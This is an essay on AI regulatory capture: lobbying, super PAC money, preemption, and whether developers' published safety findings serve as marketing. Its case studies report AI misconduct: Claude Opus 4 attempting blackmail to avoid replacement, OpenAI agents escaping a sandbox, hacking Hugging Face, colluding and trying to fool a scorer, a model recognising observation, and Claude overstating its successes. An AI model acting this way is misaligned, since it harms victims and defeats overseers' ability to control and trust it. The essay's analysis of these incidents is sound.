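People often support the same rule for different reasons, a pattern Yandle (1983) named in *Bootleggers and Baptists*. Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained because the bans closed their legal competitors. The Independent Institute explains support for Prohibition the same way. Yandle's experience as a regulatory economist had convinced him that industry wanted protection from competition, new technology and losses. He wrote that a carefully constructed regulation could provide this protection while citizens believed that it served only the public (quoted in Cafe Hayek, *Quotation of the Day*, 2025).

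The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied the "Bootleggers and Baptists" model to AI in 2023. He cast people who sincerely feared AI as the Baptists and chief executives who would profit from regulatory barriers as the bootleggers.

The model explains how a coalition forms, but not whether the rule is good. A Sunday ban might have reduced drunkenness even though bootleggers liked it. The model also works best when the sincere supporters and those who profit are separate groups. Anthropic's staff may sincerely want safety reports while its shareholders profit from the trouble the reports cause Meta, and no lobbying record could separate the two motives. Opponents of regulation form such coalitions too. A former congressional staffer told Kevin Wei and his co-authors, whose study of capture comes next, that companies support people whose convictions already match their interests, rather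 than paying anyone to change their mind.

### What policy experts feared in 2024

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on 17 interviews about capture in American AI policy, held in January and February 2024. Two were with a current and a former congressional staffer, five with academics and researchers, six with people at American think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, and four with policy experts at European and British organisations. The interviewers did not approach anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose models at the time. They asked what AI regulation should achieve and what companies wanted from it, then showed interviewees a list of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most.

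Most of the experts feared that industry influence would produce weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using policy to affect competition, and two of them doubted this was happening. One said AI developers had not yet commercialised their products successfully, so they were not trying to protect a market. The other, an economist, thought talk of regulatory barriers made no sense when a training run cost a billion dollars. Most of the experts did not believe that industry had already captured American policy on general-purpose AI.

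In 15 of the interviews, experts named agenda-setting, or steering which problems and remedies policymakers consider, as an important channel of influence. Examples included warnings that regulation would mean losing a race with China, and voluntary policies such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which some thought could become the template for law. Experts mentioned direct advocacy, such as private meetings, in 13 interviews, influence over academics in 10, and control of information about AI systems in 9.

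The sample was small, selected partly for convenience, and left out the people who know most about the companies' motives. The interviews also took place before any American state had a frontier AI law. The point about unsuccessful products is out of date, given Anthropic's reported revenue rate of $65 billion, but the economist's point still holds because training at the frontier has become more expensive. The findings are better evidence of what experts feared than of what companies did, but they do count against the assumption that entry barriers are the main danger. Scholars do accuse the industry of having already captured regulators. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) alleges interference by large AI companies and complicity by governments.

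### Four premises

The charge that a large developer captured a disclosure law combines four premises:

1. The firm sought the rule.
2. The firm shaped what the rule says.
3. The firm gains from the rule against its rivals.
4. The public loses.

Letters, testimony, lobbying records and payments can show that a firm sought a rule. Evidence from early in the legislative process is stronger, because a firm may endorse a bill once it can no longer stop it. Showing that the firm shaped the rule requires comparing successive drafts and tracing a change to the firm's request. Compliance costs and market outcomes help show whether the rule gives the firm an advantage over rivals. Whether the public loses depends on how the value of the published information compares with the cost of producing it.

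A firm's support for a bill shows, at most, that it sought the rule. For example, a carmaker that already fits airbags in every car might campaign for a law requiring them without having written any of it. The carmaker would gain an advantage only over competitors that don't already fit airbags, because the law would raise their costs, but it would also make their passengers safer.

All four premises must also be about the same rule. For example, a firm that asked for licensing and became subject to a disclosure law two years later did not get what it asked for.

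For the state laws, the premise about rivals is weak when the rivals are exempt start-ups, but more plausible when they are other large developers. The former congressional staffer in the study by Wei and colleagues suggested that a big company may want the law to copy its existing practices, so that its competitors have to spend money to catch up and it does not. Anthropic published system cards and a safety policy before SB 53, so a law requiring them would cost it less than it would cost a large rival that had done less. That would give Anthropic an advantage over some of the richest companies in the world, but it would not entrench incumbents against new entrants, which is what critics usually mean by entrenchment.

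### Who supported and opposed which measure

The table covers the first two premises for four incumbents. A dash means that the company took no prominent public position.

| Measure | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing agency, May 2023 | Proposed it | — | Preferred to rely on existing regulators | — |
| SB 1047, 2024 | Opposed | Asked for changes, then cautiously favourable | Opposed | Opposed |
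| SB 53, 2025 | Asked for an alternative route to compliance; accepted the law after it passed | Endorsed before the final vote | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
| RAISE, 2025 | Welcomed it after the governor signed | Criticised an early version, later supported it | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
| Moratorium on state AI laws, 2025 | Wanted federal law to displace state laws | Opposed | Reportedly lobbied for it | Reportedly lobbied for it |
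| Political money, 2025–2026 | $25 million from its president and his wife; none known from the company | $20 million, or about $40 million by a later report | Donations to both parties through a company committee | Plans for $65 million in state elections |
| Mandatory federal rules, by September 2026 | Called for them | Proposed tests that could block a release | — | — |

The clearest request for a barrier to entry came on 16 May 2023, when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI systems above a certain level of capability and be able to take the licence away. He added that the rules should not slow down smaller companies, researchers or open-source models. Stigler would have expected an incumbent to want licensing, so Altman's testimony is fair evidence that OpenAI sought a rule that could have protected it. But Congress did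 not create the agency, and no American state has enacted such a licensing rule.

OpenAI's later conduct is hard to reconcile with a consistent plan to obtain regulation. Wei and colleagues cite reports that AI companies fought the EU's proposed rules for general-purpose models, and observe that many firms that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private. In 2024, OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047, while Elon Musk supported it.

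Anthropic's role in SB 1047 is good evidence that a company can shape a bill. It asked legislators for several changes, including limits on the state's power to act before any harm had occurred. Legislators adopted several of its requests, and Anthropic then wrote to the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The changes reduced the bill's burden on every developer it covered, so although Anthropic may have been serving its own interest, it wasn't raising a barrier to entry.

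SB 53 comes closest to meeting the first two premises. Anthropic endorsed it in September 2025, before the legislature's final vote, and says it proposed an early version of the revenue exemption. The company's published documents may also have influenced the law by example. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI is especially prone to capture because the technology changes quickly, a few firms hold most of the resources, and lawmakers depend on those firms for expertise. This plausibly explains how an incumbent's practices become law, but the part of SB 53 that Anthropic most clearly claims as its own idea exempts its smaller competitors.

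The other incumbents did not ask for SB 53. In August 2025, OpenAI urged the governor to treat a developer as compliant with California's rules if it had signed the EU's Code of Practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency, which would have reduced OpenAI's own work. If the largest developers had been seeking protection from competition together, one would expect more than one of them to have supported the bill, so a joint scheme is unlikely. The others' reluctance doesn't rule out that Anthropic sought such protection, since one incumbent can seek a rule that the others dislike, and some firms oppose a strict draft only to get a milder one.

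Anthropic's record on RAISE is less consistent. In June 2025 Jack Clark criticised the bill on X, partly because large fines for minor violations could endanger smaller companies. A year later, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) listed it with SB 53 and Illinois' SB 315 among the laws Anthropic had helped to pass. New York had meanwhile cut the fines and dropped the ban on unreasonably risky models, which brought the law closer to what large developers could accept. These changes would be an example of corrosive capture if someone showed that they resulted from industry lobbying and left the public worse off. In that case, the large developers would have gained from a weaker rule.

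Amodei explains that Anthropic chose transparency in 2025 because nobody yet knew what form the risks would take, and detailed rules might have imposed pointless work while missing the real dangers. Developers' reports would supply the evidence for narrower laws later. By June 2026 he thought the risks had become clear enough to justify more than transparency. He proposed a regime modelled on aircraft regulation, in which the government could block or reverse a model's release if it failed safety standards, and he promised substantial financial backing for the company's proposals. Anthropic has therefore both sought a testing rule and proposed its content, but the effects on rivals and the public remain open to debate.

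OpenAI moved in the same direction in September 2026, when Reuters reported that it was pushing for mandatory national safety rules. Three states had passed laws by then, so OpenAI could avoid binding rules only if Congress removed the state ones. Voters were also growing more concerned about AI after a series of AI-enabled hacks. OpenAI may have changed its position in response to these pressures, but Altman's 2023 testimony is also consistent with the company having always preferred a single federal regulator and returning to that position when it became achievable. The public record cannot settle which is right. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Sam Liccardo, a Democratic congressman from Silicon Valley, said that month that both large developers and safety advocates already supported disclosure, transparency and outside audits. If he is right, large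 developers are abandoning the opposition they showed in 2024 and 2025.

### Political money in 2025 and 2026

Political spending can show how much a company or its investors care about a policy. Two networks of *super PACs*, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums in federal elections, took opposite sides on AI in the 2026 midterms.

Leading the Future wants a single, national approach to AI regulation. It received $25 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, and $100 million from sources tied to the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026). Andreessen Horowitz holds a large stake in OpenAI, whose global policy chief reportedly helped conceive Leading the Future. OpenAI and Anthropic both say they are independent of the networks linked to them. Brockman pulled out of giving a further $25 million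 in September 2026, according to a New York Times report relayed in the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*.

Andreessen Horowitz is hard to place in a dispute between incumbents and entrants. The Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) says the firm has billions of dollars in AI start-ups, including the coding company Cursor. Its opposition to state laws might reflect the start-ups' interests, OpenAI's or both. The same article reports that Meta planned to put $20 million into a committee in California and $45 million into another for state elections.

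On the other side, Public First Action, a non-profit with its own super PACs, supports candidates who want stricter oversight. Anthropic pledged it $20 million in February 2026. According to Transformer's *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections*, an Anthropic spokesperson said the company had barred the group from using the money to influence federal elections, although news reports generally assumed it would pay for election advertising. In September, Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* put the group's total at $80 million and said half had come from Anthropic. This implies about $40 million, and it is unclear whether the restriction covers the later money. Some other donors are anonymous, so outsiders cannot fully trace who paid for the advertising.

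The networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, the state legislator who wrote RAISE and ran for Congress in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and Public First $15 million for him, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. He lost the Democratic primary in June. OpenAI's president and one of its large investors financed a campaign against Bores, which would be strange if incumbents as a group had obtained RAISE for their own protection.

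Critics can answer that Anthropic is an incumbent too, and that money linked to it went to the side supporting disclosure laws. But the governors of California and New York had signed the laws in dispute, SB 53 and RAISE, before Anthropic announced its gift, so the money could not have helped pass them. It could help defend those laws or win stricter ones.

By the elections in November, Public First had spent more than $63 million and Leading the Future at least $54 million, NDTV Profit reports. Public First backed 17 congressional candidates, and ten won, including Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53. Leading the Future's candidates won 41 of 48 races, with two undecided, but many of them held safe seats, so the figures don't show which network had more influence. The results are also weak evidence of what voters think of disclosure, because Leading the Future planned from the start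 to advertise on subjects such as immigration and economic opportunity, even if its advertisements never mentioned AI.

### Preemption as a separate test

The two networks disagree most about *preemption*, in which a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject. UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*, which relays a TechCrunch report, calls this a key point of contention. A firm's position on preemption is a better test of its motives than its position on SB 53, because more money is at stake.

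A federal law can set a floor, which lets states require more, or a ceiling, which stops them from doing so. A large developer would benefit more from a ceiling with few federal duties than from a disclosure law. SB 53 imposes compliance costs on such a company and gives it almost no advantage over start-ups, because they are exempt. A ceiling with few duties would spare the company the state reports, audits and fines, and would also protect it from stricter laws that states might pass later. Exempt start-ups would get almost no relief if the state frontier laws were removed.

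Carpenter and Moss discuss preemption as a means of corrosive capture. Their examples include two federal banking agencies that stopped states from applying their own mortgage laws to national banks and federally chartered savings institutions in the 1990s and early 2000s.

The proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws would have blocked state rules without setting a federal one, and Anthropic opposed it in 2025 for that reason. The Financial Times reported that June that lobbyists for Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon were urging the Senate to pass it. In March, OpenAI had asked the White House for federal preemption combined with a voluntary partnership between companies and the government. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the moratorium from a budget bill. The evidence that incumbents sought freedom from state rules is therefore stronger than the evidence that they sought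 disclosure laws. But the same standard of proof applies to both claims, and lobbying against state rules does not by itself prove self-interest, because a company can sincerely believe that fifty sets of rules would be bad for the country.

Start-ups have their own reason to want uniform rules. Suppose complying with one state's AI law costs a company $50,000 a year. If twenty states pass different laws, the company pays $1 million, which is a tenth of the revenue of a start-up earning $10 million but trivial for Google. One national law would cut the start-up's bill to $50,000. This fixed-cost argument is sound wherever the state laws cover the start-up, but it gives start-ups hardly any reason to object to SB 53, RAISE or SB 315.

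The federal proposal of 2026 would also do less for most start-ups than this example suggests. It began in June as the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, whose safety provisions later became the FRONTIER Act. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the draft would displace state laws that specifically regulate how developers build AI models before deployment. State rules on how people use AI would remain, as would general privacy and consumer protection laws. A start-up that builds a hiring tool on Claude would still face rules on hiring tools that differ by state. A start-up that trains its own model would gain more. Saxena reports that, according to Trahan's office, the proposal would displace the California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and part of the state's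 law on marking AI-generated content.

The proposal would remove some of large developers' state duties but add federal ones, so it is not a weak ceiling like the moratorium. The June draft required large frontier developers to hire an independent verification organization, whereas the July version, the FRONTIER Act, requires this only of very large ones. The change reduces the burden on the smaller companies covered by the proposal but not on the largest.

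The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that groups representing industry, civil society and labour all opposed the draft. The House Democratic Commission on AI also opposed it within hours of its release. Leading the Future backed Obernolte in his California primary, as Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC* reported in May, shortly before the draft appeared. That backing shows that the network supports Obernolte, but not that it influenced his bill.

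The June draft's preemption of state laws and its main disclosure and audit duties would both expire after three years unless Congress renewed them. If Congress renewed only the preemption, large developers would face weak federal rules that states could not exceed, an outcome the Senate refused them in 2025.

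## Published safety findings as marketing

Developers can influence legislators through what they publish about their own models, even without lobbying. A senator may read in a newspaper about an alarming test result from a system card, and no lobbying record will show that influence. If such findings are really advertising, legislators have been basing laws on it.

In its strongest form, the charge is that even honest safety warnings can serve as marketing. A warning that a model could break into a bank's computers also implies that the model is extremely good with computers. People discount that claim when a salesperson makes it, but may believe it when the company seems to be speaking against its own interest. An investor might conclude that the developer is ahead of its rivals, and a legislator might conclude that only a few responsible companies should handle such a product.

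Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) argues that companies present system cards as if they were legally required, like the side effects listed in a drug commercial, but publish them voluntarily, and that the result may be "the best advertising money can't buy". Its example is OpenAI's 2023 system card for GPT-4, which described how the model got a human worker to solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots, but omitted the testers' prompts and interventions. System cards were voluntary in 2023, but SB 53 now makes much of a large developer's system card compulsory.

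Critics dismissed AI companies' safety warnings as marketing before any disclosure law existed. When AI executives warned of extinction in 2023, the media theorist Douglas Rushkoff called it bluffing and compared them to someone shouting "hold me back!" He also told Popular Science, in *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*, that most of them meant well. Goble reports in *AI Guardrails Aren't Just About Safety. They're About Who Gets to Decide* that the investor Michael Burry called the warnings of September 2026 "hype and puffery", and replies that a real danger and a commercial advantage can coexist.

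### Criti-hype

The historian of technology Lee Vinsel coined *criti-hype* in 2021 for criticism that feeds on hype and adds to it. The critic accepts a company's claim that its product will transform society but says the transformation will be terrible, so the critic and the company both spread the belief that the product works. Belshaw's *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* connects the term with the writer Cory Doctorow's remarks on the "mind-control ray" that Mark Zuckerberg keeps offering to investors. Critics who warn that Meta's advertising can control minds are repeating the company's own sales pitch.

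Vinsel was criticising academics and journalists. According to the National Education Policy Center's *Start Where the Pain Is*, he complained in 2024 that they studied fashionable technologies that few people used yet and neglected the ones already doing harm. Vinsel's term fits a developer's own findings less well, because the developer has run the tests and knows the results, while a critic who repeats a company's claims usually has no private information.

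In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime sceptic about AI companies' promises, blames sincere believers. He argues that their warnings made the companies far more powerful than they deserved to be, and that government eventually believed the story. His claim is about the effect of the warnings, so it could be true however honest they are.

Calling a warning criti-hype also doesn't show that it is false. *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*, an essay by critics of AI, argues that dismissing such warnings as advertising isn't enough to understand what is going on. A drug company could advertise a sedative by warning how strong it is, and the warning could still be true.

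### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a statement *cheap talk* if making it costs the speaker nothing, whether or not it is true. A *costly signal* is a statement that would be expensive to make if it were false. A carmaker's claim that its engines last ten years is cheap talk. A ten-year warranty is a costly signal, because the carmaker has to pay for repairs if the engines fail sooner.

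Suppose that one new model in five is truly dangerous. If developers announce a danger for 90% of the dangerous models and also for 90% of the harmless ones, an announcement is uninformative, and a reader should still put the chance of danger at 20%. Now suppose false alarms are so expensive that developers raise them for only 10% of harmless models. Then

P(dangerous, given an announcement) = (0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 0.69

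The announcement raises the chance from 20% to 69%. It can do this only if the developer gains more from being believed than it loses by raising a true alarm, but less than it loses by raising a false one.

Withholding a model is a rather poor signal that it is dangerous, because withholding costs the developer less when the alarm is false. A developer gives up a great deal of revenue by withholding an extraordinary model, but little by withholding one that is ordinary or too expensive to run for many customers. A false alarm harms the developer mainly when outsiders can check it and the developer loses credibility.

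### Four tests for a published finding

Four questions help with any particular finding:

- Did outsiders confirm it?
- Did publication cost the developer anything?
- Did the headline match the full report?
- Did the developer ask for a rule on the strength of it?

Only outside confirmation directly helps establish whether the finding is true. The other answers are evidence about why the developer published it. A request for a rule is particularly ambiguous evidence of motive, because a developer that sincerely believed the finding would probably make one too.

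| Finding | Outside confirmation | Cost to the developer | Headline and report | Request for a rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 withheld, 2019 | Of the ability, but not of the danger | Low | Headlines went further | Nothing binding |
| Blackmail by Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Outsiders can rerun later versions of the test | Bad publicity | Many headlines left out the artificial setting | A federal disclosure standard |
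| Espionage using Claude, November 2025 | None in public | Admission of misuse | Report more modest than the headline | None in the report |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Yes, with reservations | Lost sales of unknown size | Fairly close | Testing rules, two months later |
| Hugging Face breach, July 2026 | Yes, for what the agents did | High | Techniques older than the wording suggested | Mandatory national rules |

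### From GPT-2 to the blackmail tests

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue almost any passage of text. It withheld the largest version, citing the risk of misuse such as fake news and spam, and released progressively larger versions until November. Newspapers reported that the model was too dangerous to release. OpenAI was more tentative and described the staged release as an experiment.

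Two graduate students at Brown University trained a similar model that August for about $50,000 and published it. This showed that others could build such a model and removed much of the reason for withholding GPT-2. OpenAI released the full model in November, saying that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. GPT-2 was not a commercial product, so OpenAI lost little by delaying it, and the publicity was enormous. OpenAI suggested that governments monitor the spread of AI but did not propose a binding rule. Of these cases, GPT-2 best fits the charge of free advertising. Still, the worry that machines would make convincing text cheap was reasonable, though it came early.

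The system card for Claude Opus 4, by contrast, reported bad behaviour. In one test, Anthropic had the model act as an assistant at an invented company, where it read emails showing that it would soon be replaced and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. Anthropic deliberately left it few options besides blackmail and accepting replacement. Even when the emails described its replacement as sharing its values, the model attempted blackmail in 84% of runs. The card described the artificial set-up, but many headlines omitted it.

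A month later Anthropic published similar tests on 16 models from several developers, along with the code. In one version, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash both attempted blackmail 96% of the time. That July, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, cautioned that research on AI scheming relied too much on anecdotes. The behaviour in the tests is well documented, but the tests could not measure how often it occurs in ordinary use.

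Reporting that its own model resorted to blackmail was a strange way for Anthropic to advertise, since a company choosing an assistant to read its staff's email would presumably prefer one that doesn't blackmail people. Anthropic limited the damage by also publishing its rivals' results, which let customers see that switching would not help much.

Anthropic used the finding politically. In June 2025, Amodei opened a New York Times article with the blackmail scenario and went on to ask for a federal transparency standard instead of the proposed moratorium on state laws. Such a standard would have required Anthropic to keep publishing results like this one. His article is the clearest example of a developer moving from an alarming finding to a request for a disclosure law, and it is as consistent with a sincere belief in the danger as with a commercial plan.

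### The espionage report and Mythos Preview

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a hacking group, which it believed had Chinese state support, had used the company's Claude Code tool against about 30 organisations, and that a few of the intrusions had succeeded. It presented this as the first reported espionage campaign run mostly by AI, with the model doing 80 to 90% of the work. Anthropic repeated in its 2026 share filing that a few of the intrusions had succeeded, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

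The claims in the full report were more modest. Claude had often overstated its successes and sometimes invented results, so the attackers had to check its work. Anthropic also corrected its initial claim that the attack made thousands of requests per second. It had made thousands in total, often several per second. Security researchers complained that Anthropic had published none of the technical traces that would let other organisations look for the same attackers. Some doubted that hackers could get so much more out of the model than other users did.

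Senator Chris Murphy responded to the report by calling for urgent regulation. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told him on X that he was being played by people who wanted regulatory capture and were using dubious studies to regulate open-source models out of existence. LeCun offered no evidence that the report was false, and Meta had an interest in open weights. But he was right that a senator had drawn a large conclusion from a claim that outsiders could not check.

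The report was a poor choice for arguing against open models, because the attackers used a closed model and still got into several organisations. A defender of closed models could answer that Anthropic detected the attackers and shut their accounts, which nobody could have done with downloaded weights. Anthropic itself proposed no law in the report. The evidence is too thin to say how much of the campaign the AI ran, and the case remains the least well supported of the five.

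On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not make Claude Mythos Preview generally available because of a "large increase in capabilities". It gave access to selected organisations so that they could find and repair weaknesses in their software. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute treats the announcement as an example of "fear, uncertainty and doubt", a phrase that the former IBM engineer Gene Amdahl coined in the 1970s to denounce aggressive marketing. Amdahl was complaining about a company that made customers nervous about a competitor's products, whereas Anthropic was making people nervous about its own.

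The UK AI Security Institute ran its own tests of Mythos Preview and reported that it was the first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-protected one. The results support Anthropic's claim of a large advance in ability, but they do not show how much harm a general release would have done.

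Anthropic gave up sales to the general public, but the cost to the company is harder to judge because outsiders cannot tell how many customers it could have served with such a large model. Two months later, Amodei proposed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, and a critic may fairly suspect that the Mythos announcement prepared the way for that proposal.

### The Hugging Face breach

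In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit security weaknesses, and had made them less likely to refuse such work. The models' *agents* (copies that act on their own to complete a task) escaped the isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, and OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own side on 19 July.

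ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’* reported that OpenAI then called the event "an unprecedented cyber incident, involving state-of-the-art cyber capabilities". A reader could easily mistake the second half of that quotation for a product description. In an interview for Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, media researcher Johannes Klingebiel objected to the talk of AI "going rogue" because he thought it shifted the blame from the company to the model and made the model seem almost alive.

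The outside evidence is unusually good. Hugging Face, which had no reason to flatter OpenAI, published its own technical account, and Pixel Envy's *Hugging Face Publishes a Technical Writeup of the OpenAI Autonomous Exploit* concludes from it that OpenAI's models did cause a severe breach with little human involvement. Two researchers from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI examining about 1,300 records of what individual agents had done. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, and that about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

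OpenAI said in July that the agents were looking for solutions to the test, but the investigators, Wijk and colleagues, later concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

Their confirmation has limits. OpenAI set the scope and could remove non-public information, and METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the work. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) notes that the investigators did not examine OpenAI's safeguards or check the company's own report. This leaves strong evidence of what the agents did but much weaker evidence of how the company let it happen. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the investigation objected that OpenAI had demanded restrictive terms and then taken full credit for an independent inquiry.

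OpenAI's wording also overstated the attack in one respect. The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind* reports that security researchers who studied the timeline found the techniques old and the attack noisy. The more unusual part seems to have been that hundreds of agents cooperated against instructions, which OpenAI's first statement did not mention.

OpenAI may have had little choice about disclosing. Linch argues in *Unreleased OpenAI Models Autonomously Hack HuggingFace* that it probably felt forced to, because Hugging Face had already gone public about the attack without knowing whose model was behind it. OpenAI's first account was also short, a contrast Fortune drew in its headline, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026). Later details were unflattering. In August OpenAI described how agents had found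 ways around its restrictions during training in May and June, and The Stack relays a Financial Times report that the company had received a warning about just this kind of incident. This sequence does not look like a planned advertising campaign, although OpenAI clearly tried to make the best of it.

Many sceptics argue that the breach was a containment failure and isn't evidence of anything alarming about AI. Townhall, a conservative site, quotes the software entrepreneur Akhil Verghese as saying that the models "did exactly what they were told to do" without adequate containment. WeLiveSecurity likewise describes the breach as a human failure to control the agents.

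The failure was real, since OpenAI had weakened the models' refusals and left a way out of the test environment. But the escape also shows that the models were inclined to leave. Verghese's description fits poorly with Wijk and colleagues' finding that agents joined the attack while recognising that it lay outside their assigned tasks. At least one agent declined to take part because it considered the activity malicious. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers also think better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

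The containment reply is also a strange argument against disclosure. If careless engineering caused the breach, outsiders need to know about such carelessness, and in this case they learned of it partly because the victim spoke up.

In July, OpenAI signed an open letter urging American policymakers to avoid premature restrictions on open models, according to Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026). In September, after the breach, it called for mandatory national rules. A company that wanted to use the breach against open-weight competitors would be unlikely to start by signing that letter.

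### When alarm has a price

Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. OpenAI gave up the revenue from a new model because of a defect that business customers would dislike. That decision is evidence that developers do not treat safety warnings simply as free advertising, since they let them interfere with sales.

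Even so, the decision doesn't prove that the model was dangerous. No outsider has published a check of the tests. A company would also shelve a product that merely worked badly, though that explanation is no more flattering to OpenAI than the model being dangerous.

The results for the earlier GPT-6 Astra were mixed, and only the drop in misaligned outcomes would make good marketing. The rate fell from 18.8% with the previous model to 3.4% in one internal test, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. OpenAI also reported that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor and that the model had begun to recognise when people were watching it.

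In the filing for its autumn 2026 share offering, Anthropic devoted 93 of 335 pages (about 28%) to warning prospective investors of risks, while SpaceX had devoted 38 of more than 250 (at most 15%) in its own, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reported that Anthropic warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and of models that might resist shutdown or attempt blackmail.

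American securities law lets investors sue over misleading filings, so these warnings aren't cheap talk in the usual sense. But they aren't a good costly signal either, because a company that leaves out a risk may face a lawsuit if it comes true, while listing an unnecessary one has almost no downside. Jay Ritter, a finance professor who studies share offerings, told CBS News that sprawling lists of risks are common. The length of the section is more like protection against lawsuits than an admission of danger or an advertisement.

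Investors were not put off. Anthropic sold its shares at $83, above its announced range of $70 to $78, and the first trade was at $111.50, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Fear may have attracted some buyers, but the company had also reported $33.2 billion in revenue for nine months, up from $2.5 billion a year earlier, which would explain a good deal of the enthusiasm by itself.

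The tone of the filing is more informative than the share price. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz read the filing closely and found that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly, treated most alignment problems as ordinary ones and played down the danger "quite a lot". If Anthropic thought fear raised its value, the prospectus was the obvious place to emphasize the danger.

Anthropic did market its own carefulness, suggesting that it was best placed to deal with the risks, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) reported that Amodei had earlier argued that businesses want models they can easily control and understand. Publishing an embarrassing test result can support that pitch, because it shows that someone ran the test. The milder charge that developers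 market their carefulness fits the evidence better than the claim that they profit from seeming dangerous.

Published warnings can also create legal trouble for developers. Moran (2026) reports in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* that a coalition of advocacy organisations is suing Anthropic and other developers for knowingly building models capable of catastrophic harm. Plaintiffs who must show that a company knew of a danger will probably quote its system cards.

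### What a legal duty changes

A developer that publishes voluntarily can choose its results. Suppose it runs 20 tests on a harmless model, and each has a 5% chance of producing something striking by luck. The chance of at least one striking result is

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64

so the developer will usually have something to announce. If it must report all 20 tests, readers can see that the other 19 found nothing. SB 53 goes some way towards this, because a large developer's risk summaries must include the results whether they are impressive, embarrassing or dull.

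A disclosure requirement also stops companies from staying silent about their safety tests. In July 2025 Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, complained that xAI had launched its Grok 4 model without any documentation of its safety tests, according to a blog post by amamreza786 (2025). An adviser to xAI replied that it was false to say the company had done no tests for dangerous capabilities. Without a published report, nobody outside the company could tell what those tests had found. Such cases are also evidence against the idea that every company would choose to publish safety findings as advertising.

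Readers have reason to ask what a developer hopes to gain when it volunteers an alarming result. Its motives matter less when the law requires publication, because the disclosure is then little evidence that the developer wanted publicity.

SB 53's penalties for misleading statements about catastrophic risk apply to statements that overstate the risk as well as those that understate it, although the law protects reasonable statements made in good faith. The penalties probably don't restrict emphasis, so a developer can put its most impressive result in the press release and the disappointing ones deep in the model card, as long as this misleads nobody.

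The duty has gaps where outsiders would most want information. California's definition of a critical safety incident might not have covered the Hugging Face breach, since nobody was hurt, and even if it had, the state keeps incident reports confidential.

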